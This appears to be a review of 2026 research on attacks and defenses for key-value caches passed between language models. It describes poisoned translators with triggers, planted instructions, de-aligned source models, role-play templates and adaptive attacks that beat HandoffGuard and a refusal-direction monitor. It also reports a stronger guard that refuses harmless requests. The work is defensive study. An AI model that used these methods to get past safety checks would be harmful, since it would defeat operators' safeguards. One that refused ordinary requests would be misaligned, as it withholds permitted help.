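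The ridge and MLP designs were vulnerable in all three model families. When the trigger was present, their compliance was 46.7–77.1%, compared with 10.0–38.3% for clean translators. For five of the six SwaT translators, it was 72.9–96.2%, compared with 28.8–46.2% for clean ones. CacheBridge was the most resistant. Each of its regressions uses few source numbers, so it is hard to fit the poisoned examples without disturbing the rest. On Llama and in one Ministral setting, poisoning CacheBridge lowered its GSM8K score by at least 24 points, which an operator would probably notice.

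### Translation error or the source's reading?

The results so far could arise because translators lose or distort information, or because they accurately pass on how the source model processed the prompt. For prompt injection, a control without a translator points fairly clearly to the second explanation. Meta-SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it can use that model's cache directly. When the undefended Llama processed the text, Meta-SecAlign followed 31.9% of AlpacaFarm's planted instructions, while its accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K stayed close to its native level.

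Changing which model read the text therefore removed about nine-tenths of the difference between Meta-SecAlign and the undefended model on AlpacaFarm, and about three-quarters on TaskTracker. The defense seems to work mainly by giving trusted and untrusted text different representations as the model reads. If another model has done the reading, most of the protection is missing even before translation.

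Translation error may even have made injections slightly less successful. On each benchmark, seven of the eight translators led to fewer successful injections than the control. The comparison isn't exact, because the reading model had 3 billion parameters in those runs and 8 billion in the control.

How the source model processes a request also affects whether the target refuses it. With the same translator and target, a de-aligned source raised HarmBench compliance by 16 to 48 points more than an aligned source did, so the difference must come from the source. Baser and colleagues also measured how active the target's refusal direction was at the end of the prompt, on a scale where 0 is the average for harmless prompts and 1 the average for harmful ones. Harmful requests scored 0.71–0.72 when the target processed them itself, but only 0.20–0.41 when a de-aligned source had processed them,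 which means the target received a version with a weak refusal signal.

This doesn't explain the settings in which both models were aligned and the target still complied more often than either model did alone. In those settings, the translation must have contributed. General damage to the target model probably isn't the reason, because translators that lost more GSM8K accuracy tended to raise compliance less (rank correlation −0.40). Translation errors could still be responsible if they fall in the few directions that matter for refusal, since such errors may have little effect on math problems.

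The translator also affects how well templates work, as the choice of calibration data shows. With eight source layers for each target layer, role-play on Qwen succeeded on 49.7% of requests through a ridge translator fitted on web text and on 74.8% through one fitted on chat. With 16 layers, the rates were 54.1% and 81.8%, so doubling the number of layers had much less effect than changing the data. Fitting on chat raised the success rate more than fitting on web text did in ten of the 12 combinations of model pair and translator type for templates, and in ten for switching. Operators of chat services would naturally fit their translators on chat, which usually helped these attacks more.

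This may be because a chat-fitted translator loses more of the information that leads to refusal, or because it is better at passing on the source model's reading of a prompt, including the effect the role-play has already had on that reading. The template tests can't separate these explanations because they compare the translated result only with the target model's native response, not the source model's. If better transmission were the whole explanation, chat-fitted translators should also pass on more from a de-aligned source. They did so in only six of the 12 combinations, which is weak evidence for the first explanation.

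Optimized text exploits the handoff more directly. In a test that added a repair step after the translator, text optimized through the whole system succeeded on 31–54% of requests for Llama. The same text succeeded on 7–18% when the target model read it itself, so most of it evidently does not exploit a weakness in the target alone.

### Evidence from a second group

All the attacks on translated KV caches described here come from one research group, which used open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The judgments of harm seem reliable, since a second language model re-judged the answers and confirmed 782 of 797 clear effects. However, the group did not check a sample of the translated answers by hand. The results may differ for larger models, and for sessions in which each model writes part of the conversation before handing it on.

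Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar problem with another kind of translator. Their small networks convert one model's internal vectors into at most 80 input vectors for another model, which also reads the user's request itself. They fitted these networks by task-loss matching on math problems and left the language models unchanged. They then compared the system with one in which the same models exchanged text, using the average harmful-compliance score on four benchmarks, from 0 to 100:

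| System | Text | Translator fitted on math | Same, with about 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 4.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 | 31.7 | 55.9 |
| Two experts and a summarizer | 12.5 | 20.8 | 69.6 |

So the target model may fail to refuse even when it reads the request itself. In the system with two models, the probability that the answer began with a refusal was 0.82 for the target alone, 0.84 with text messages and 0.29 with the translator. Forcing the answer to begin with "Sorry" lowered the compliance score from 31.1 to 1.6. The target could evidently still refuse, but the translated vectors made it less likely to begin a refusal. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training on math problems rewards the translator for getting an answer but not for preserving refusals.

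The poisoned examples sometimes caused a noticeable loss of accuracy. On a set of math problems, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in the two-model system but by 44.8 points in the one with a summarizer. A stronger attack, which rewarded both harmful compliance and good answers to ordinary questions, avoided this loss. In the summarizer system, it raised the compliance score to 95.9 while math accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.6%. These systems used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and did not translate KV caches, so the results support the general concern but not the specific numbers from Baser's group.

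### Agents that share one model

AI agents with different roles can run on copies of the same model and pass KV caches to each other without a translator. An attacker who can change a cache in transit can still do harm, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* with four agents based on Qwen3 4B. They compared caches from clean runs with caches from runs in which misleading text had caused a wrong answer, and extracted the typical difference. Adding this difference to the cache in a new run could reproduce the effect without the misleading text.

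On GSM8K, this lowered accuracy from 87% to between 43% and 50%, depending on which handoff was altered. The same method applied to an agent's own internal vectors lowered accuracy to 69% at worst. Random changes of the same size usually did much less damage, and the altered handoffs kept 92% of their effect on new problems. These results come from the strongest settings found, however, and accuracy averaged 74% across all valid settings that altered both keys and values.

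In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied agents that send a coordinator a short readable message along with their cache. Replacing part of one agent's cache with random values reduced the coordinator's accuracy to almost zero, even though the message still looked plausible. A white-box attack lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 32.3% to 7.7% on 65 questions. A filter that looked for vectors of unusual size did not detect this attack.

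Both studies measured wrong answers, not compliance with harmful requests. Their attackers also need access to the caches or to the machines that produce them. *HijackKV* (2026) shows that an attacker can hijack a model's output through the way a service reuses the model's own cached text. With a translator, an attacker who plants instructions or publishes templates needs even less access, because they only have to write text that the source model will read.

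## 2026: defenses for translated caches

Baser and colleagues tested three defenses against their own attacks. All three leave the target model unchanged, so an operator can add them to an existing system. They focused on the de-aligned source model, the only attack that had worked in all 24 settings.

### Adding refusals to the calibration data

Ordinary calibration data contain few refusals, so one remedy is to add some. Baser's group refitted the ridge translator from Qwen3 14B to 32B on 300 or 500 passages of web text plus 500 conversations in which the model refuses a harmful request. They then replaced the source with a de-aligned copy and sent 283 harmful requests. The target complied with 51.6% of these through the original translator and about 32% through the refitted one, compared with 20.5% without a translator. The added conversations therefore removed about 60% of the extra compliance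 caused by the de-aligned source. Perplexity on web text, which measures how badly the target predicts the next token, rose only from 8.36 to at most 8.48.

The true benefit may be smaller. The calibration data included 300 HarmBench requests, as many as the group's test and validation sets contain together, and some of the 283 test requests also came from HarmBench. The calibration and test requests may therefore overlap. The group also doesn't report how often harmless requests were refused in this test, so the refitted translator may have made refusals more likely in general.

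According to the group, the remaining 12 points arise because a translator converts whatever the source model encodes, and a de-aligned source's cache already encodes that the model will comply.

Experiments without a translator support this explanation. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to show 12 behaviors, then swapped caches between the original and fine-tuned versions. Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests generally carried over with the cache, while skills such as extracting data records mostly did not. One model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache, but gave them 4.8% of the time when the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for both prompt and answer. The fine-tuning was light, and more heavily trained models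 seemed to rely less on their caches.

Most of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat format, which were the same in every training example. The last prompt token mattered a lot for misaligned answers. In the tests by Baser's group, the target model processes that token itself. This may preserve some of the target model's own behavior, but evidently not enough.

### Repairing the cached values

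VReparo is the repair that Lin and colleagues developed for caches shared between variants of one model. It leaves the keys alone and corrects the values. For every layer and head, it learns an affine map that brings the reused values v̂ closer to the target model's own values v. A simple fit of this kind minimizes

Σᵢ ‖A v̂ᵢ + b − vᵢ‖² + λ‖A − I‖²

where the second term keeps A close to the identity matrix I. In a direction that the fitting data don't cover, a value then passes through almost unchanged, whereas an ordinary ridge penalty would shrink it to zero. The operator sets the strength of the correction with a test that limits refusals of harmless requests.

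Baser and colleagues applied VReparo to the output of each translator. It undid much of the harm caused by translation alone. With the default Qwen translator, it cut the success rate of role-play from 54.7% of requests to 27.7%, close to the native rate of 26.4%. It also cut the success rate of attack text that the group had optimized without VReparo from 50% to 15%.

VReparo did much less against a de-aligned source. The target still complied with 26.7–56.2% of HarmBench requests on Qwen and up to 58.8% on Llama, compared with 18.8% and 30.0% natively. VReparo also failed against attack text optimized with the defense in place, which succeeded on 36% of requests on Qwen but only 5% when the target model read the text itself. The earlier drop to 15% therefore shows only that VReparo works against text that wasn't optimized to get past it.

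The repair can also reduce accuracy, as it did on GSM8K, from 42.8% to 5.6%, with the Llama SwaT translator fitted on web text. For six of the eight poisoned Llama translators, the rule for setting the repair's strength led to no correction, presumably because those translators behave normally without the trigger.

### HandoffGuard

Baser's group then designed HandoffGuard, which also corrects the translated cache but learns to do so from attacks. For each token and layer, it joins the keys and values of all heads into one long vector and computes

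[k; v] ← [k; v] + r · U · GELU(D · [k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖])

The matrix D reduces the vector to 64 numbers, the simple nonlinear function GELU transforms them, and U turns the result into a correction. The factor r scales the correction to the size of the token's own vector. U starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing. Passing every correction through only 64 numbers keeps the guard small. For Ministral, it has about 10 million parameters, while the translator has about a billion.

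Training minimizes

Σ over the first 32 answer tokens of KL(p_native ‖ p_guarded)

averaged over the training prompts. This is the kind of loss that KV-Lingo uses, with the corrected cache in place of the translated one, but here many of the caches come from a de-aligned source. The guard has to reproduce the target's native reply, which is usually a refusal for a harmful request and an ordinary answer for a harmless one. It therefore gains nothing by making the target refuse everything.

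The group trained two versions on 400 harmful, 400 harmless and 200 borderline prompts. The milder version alternates between caches from the aligned source and a de-aligned copy. The stronger version also trains on altered inputs. On half of the steps, an optimizer slightly changes the source model's input vectors to push the target toward a compliant answer. The target models complied with these percentages of HarmBench requests:

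| Target | Native | Source | No guard | Milder guard | Stronger guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 25.0 | Aligned | 35.0 | 20.4 | 8.8 |
| | | De-aligned | 57.1 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen | 18.8 | Aligned | 20.4 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| | | De-aligned | 60.4 | 23.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama | 30.0 | Aligned | 14.2 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| | | De-aligned | 51.7 | 26.7 | 14.6 |

With a de-aligned source, the milder guard brought all three models within 4.5 points of their native rates. On Llama with an aligned source, where translation had made the target refuse more, the guard raised compliance from 14.2% to 19.6%, as expected of a guard that imitates native replies.

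Compared with unguarded translation, the milder guard lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 1.8 points and raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.6 to 10.0 points. Refusals of harmless requests stayed within 1.2 points of the native rate.

The stronger guard lowered compliance below the native rate, so it must have made the target refuse requests it would normally answer. On Llama, the guard raised the refusal rate on a set of safe prompts from 6.8% to 14.0%, and the target refused 87.4% of harmless requests phrased as role-play. Baser and colleagues recommend the milder version by default.

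Both versions were trained only on the default ridge translator. The stronger one also worked with CacheBridge on Llama, but on Qwen it lowered compliance only from 55.0% to 33.8%. Retraining it for CacheBridge lowered compliance to 19.6%. The tests used the same de-aligned copies as the training, so it is unclear how well the guard works against other copies. The guards had mixed results against templates. On Qwen, the milder guard cut the success rate of role-play templates from 50.9% to 25.2%, about the native rate. On Llama, templates that distract the model became more effective with the guards, succeeding 45–62% of the time, compared with 29.6% natively.

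On long prompts, the guard takes 3.6–8.2% as long as the target's own prefill. At NVIDIA's best speedup of 25 times, translation takes 4% as long as prefill, so adding the guard would reduce the speedup to between 8 and 13 times. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different tests.

### Refusing instead of ignoring

Baser's group also used the Llama guards, without retraining, to protect Meta-SecAlign from planted instructions. On AlpacaFarm, the share of planted instructions it followed fell from 29.6% to 10.0% with the milder guard and to zero with the stronger one. But when Meta-SecAlign ignores a planted instruction on its own, it still carries out the user's task, while the guarded model often refused the whole request. With the milder guard, it refused 24.2% of inputs that contained an injection and none of the clean ones. With the stronger guard, it refused 94% of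 inputs that contained an injection and 18% of the clean ones.

The group suggests that the guard treats the planted text as a harmful request because it was trained on harmful requests. Refusing is safer than obeying an attacker, but it lets anyone who can plant text in a web page stop the agent from using that page.

### Attacks that take the guard into account

The group tested the stronger guard against attackers who know its weights. Small optimized changes to the source's input vectors succeeded on 20–43% of requests, compared with 53–83% without the guard. Larger changes broke every system. Optimized text did no better than it had without the guard, but these tests used only 10 or 20 requests per model.

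In the most effective attack, the attacker fine-tuned a de-aligned copy of the source model for 300 steps, with the translator, guard and target in place, to make the target begin its answers compliantly. HarmBench compliance reached 73.3% on Ministral, 75.0% on Llama and 87.5% on Qwen. The guard gave no protection on Qwen, where the same kind of attack without a guard reached 80.0%.

Measurements along the target model's refusal direction help explain this. With an ordinary de-aligned source, the guard raised the refusal signal for harmful requests from 0.20–0.41 to 0.68–0.76, about the native level. With the retrained source, the signal stayed at 0.71–0.81, yet the target complied. The cache made the target begin with a compliant phrase even though the target still represented the request as harmful. A monitor that measured only the refusal direction would have missed the attack.

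A source model retrained without the guard in place achieved only 12.1% compliance against it on Qwen and 9.2% on Llama. Baser and colleagues conclude that operators must keep the guard's weights private, but that may not be enough. An attacker who has the other models could train a similar guard with the published method and retrain the source against that one. The group didn't test this transfer attack, in which the attacker's guard is the surrogate. They also didn't report their adaptive attacks against the milder guard, the one they recommend.

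### Limiting what a cache reveals

Encryption can protect a cache from eavesdroppers in transit, but the receiving agent still has to decrypt it. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) try to remove private information from the cache before the sender passes it on. They train a transformation against a decoder that is trained to reconstruct the sender's private input. Training alternates between improving the decoder and adjusting the transformation so that the decoder fails but the receiving agents can still do their task. Depending on the version, the decoder is given either a single cache or every cache in the system.

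For four agents based on Qwen3 4B, working in sequence on a privacy benchmark called PrivacyLens, the results in percent were:

| Protection | Successful reconstruction attacks | Task accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Random noise | 33.2 | 42.0 | 28.5 |
| LCGuard, single cache | 25.9 | 67.1 | 65.0 |
| LCGuard, all caches | 21.6 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

LCGuard protected private inputs better than adding noise did and preserved far more of the agents' usefulness. About a fifth of the attacks still succeeded against it. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are less trustworthy because the paper reports identical attack and helpfulness figures for two benchmarks.

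Asif and colleagues leave agents with different architectures to future work. Translation could make protecting the cache harder. If Baser's group is right that a useful translator must reproduce the target's first-layer vectors, anyone who intercepts the translated cache can use those vectors to look up the tokens. A transformation would have to prevent that lookup while keeping the cache usable by the target.

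### Signing a cache

An operator can also check that nobody changed a cache after it left the sender. Brito and Baquero turned to this after they failed to detect malicious caches by their content. A filter for unusually large vectors caught every crude attack on 65 questions but none of the optimized ones. A learned detector also failed against an attacker who took it into account. Using the detector to choose which agent's cache to discard gave 9.2% correct answers, compared with 10.8% for discarding one at random.

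Their alternative is a keyed manifest. The sender lists its identity, the session, the model, the shape of the cache, and short digests of the cache and the readable message that goes with it. It then computes

tag = HMAC(secret key, manifest)

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The receiver recomputes the digests and the tag and rejects the cache if anything differs. In a replay of recorded runs, the check accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The records held descriptions of the caches rather than their full contents, so the evidence that the check detects a change to a single number comes from smaller tests.

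Once a cache is rejected, the receiver can ignore the affected agent or rely on that agent's readable message. On the 65 questions, ignoring the agent gave 33.8% correct answers, and relying on its message gave 18.5%. On 100 questions from another benchmark, ignoring the agent gave 45% and relying on its message gave 46%, compared with 47% when nothing had gone wrong.

These agents all use the same model. With a translator, the receiver has to check the tag before translation, because translation changes almost every number in the cache. If the translator runs on a separate machine, that machine must check the source's tag and sign its own output, and the operator has to trust that machine too.

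### A watermark inside the cache

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the proof of origin in the cache itself. The sender watermarks chosen keys and values with small positive and negative changes, in a pattern set by a secret key. To check for the watermark, a verifier multiplies the received numbers by the expected signs and averages the results. This makes the watermark's contributions all positive, so they add up, while the cache's ordinary contents mostly cancel. The watermark is fragile by design, so tampering disturbs the pattern and lowers the average.

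The pattern also depends on the input, which prevents an attacker from reusing a valid cache for another question. In tests with four agents, the method verified all 1,500 handoffs without a false alarm and rejected 99.8% of reused caches. It also identified all 17 altered layers in a test of partial tampering. Accuracy on GSM8K was 92.4% with the watermark and 92.0% without it.

Unlike a manifest, the watermark can show which layers changed. Later agents can also check it, because each agent adds to the cache without replacing earlier entries. But all the agents must share one architecture, and a translator would probably destroy the watermark by mixing the cached values.

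Beheshti and Xu argue that their method closes a gap in keyed manifests because a compromised agent can't produce a valid watermark without the key. But each agent in their design holds its own key, and they acknowledge that they only partly address an agent that uses its key to watermark a corrupted cache. If a compromised agent can't access the key, it can't produce a valid HMAC tag either.

### Authentic but unsafe

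Suppose an honest source model reads a web page with a planted instruction. It computes the cache correctly and signs it, and the cache reaches the target unaltered. Every check succeeds, but the target may still follow the instruction. The same is true of a jailbreak template, because the attacker changes only the text that the source reads. Brito and Baquero acknowledge that their manifest detects changes made after the handoff, but that a compromised sender can sign a malicious cache.

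Authentication is more useful against a substituted source model. An operator who accepts only caches signed by a machine known to run the approved weights can exclude a de-aligned copy. The sender supplies the model name in a manifest, so the operator would need separate evidence of what the machine is running. Even then, authentication doesn't prevent refusals from being lost in a translator that nobody has tampered with.

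### Letting the target model read the text

The simplest remedy is to have the target model process untrusted text itself. This restores Meta-SecAlign's defense against planted instructions. It also bypasses the translator and the source model, so neither can weaken a refusal, though the target's own weaknesses remain.

The time lost by reading natively depends mainly on the length of the text. Native reading can be faster than translation for short texts, but it would substantially slow an agent that reads many long documents. In NVIDIA's test, translation saved almost seven seconds on each 32,768-token prompt.

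Sending a short text message takes less computation than rereading everything, but it can lose information. In tests by Brito and Baquero on 7,405 questions, agents based on Qwen3 4B answered 45.0% correctly when they shared caches and 24.4% when they shared short messages. Rereading the full text may avoid this loss. On the smaller set of 65 questions, a single model given all the evidence as text answered 27.7% correctly and agents that shared caches answered 33.8%, a difference of only four questions.

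An operator might prefer to translate only the trusted part of a long context and have the target process the untrusted part directly. According to Baser and colleagues, published translators transfer the whole context in one piece, and none can attach a translated segment to the target's existing cache. But if the untrusted text comes last, the target can process it on top of the translated cache, as it already does with the last token. Nobody seems to have tested whether Meta-SecAlign's defense works in this setup. The reverse arrangement, in which the target processes its instructions directly and receives the untrusted page in translated form, would probably fail because the defense depends on how the model itself processes untrusted text.

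Native reading can also serve as a check. *SAFE-KV* (2026), which deals with cache reuse within one model, uses a full prefill as its standard for safe behavior. An operator of a translator could similarly run a sample of requests with the translated cache and again with native reading, then compare the answers. This would reveal refusals lost on those requests, but it would miss a poisoned translator unless a sampled request contained the trigger.
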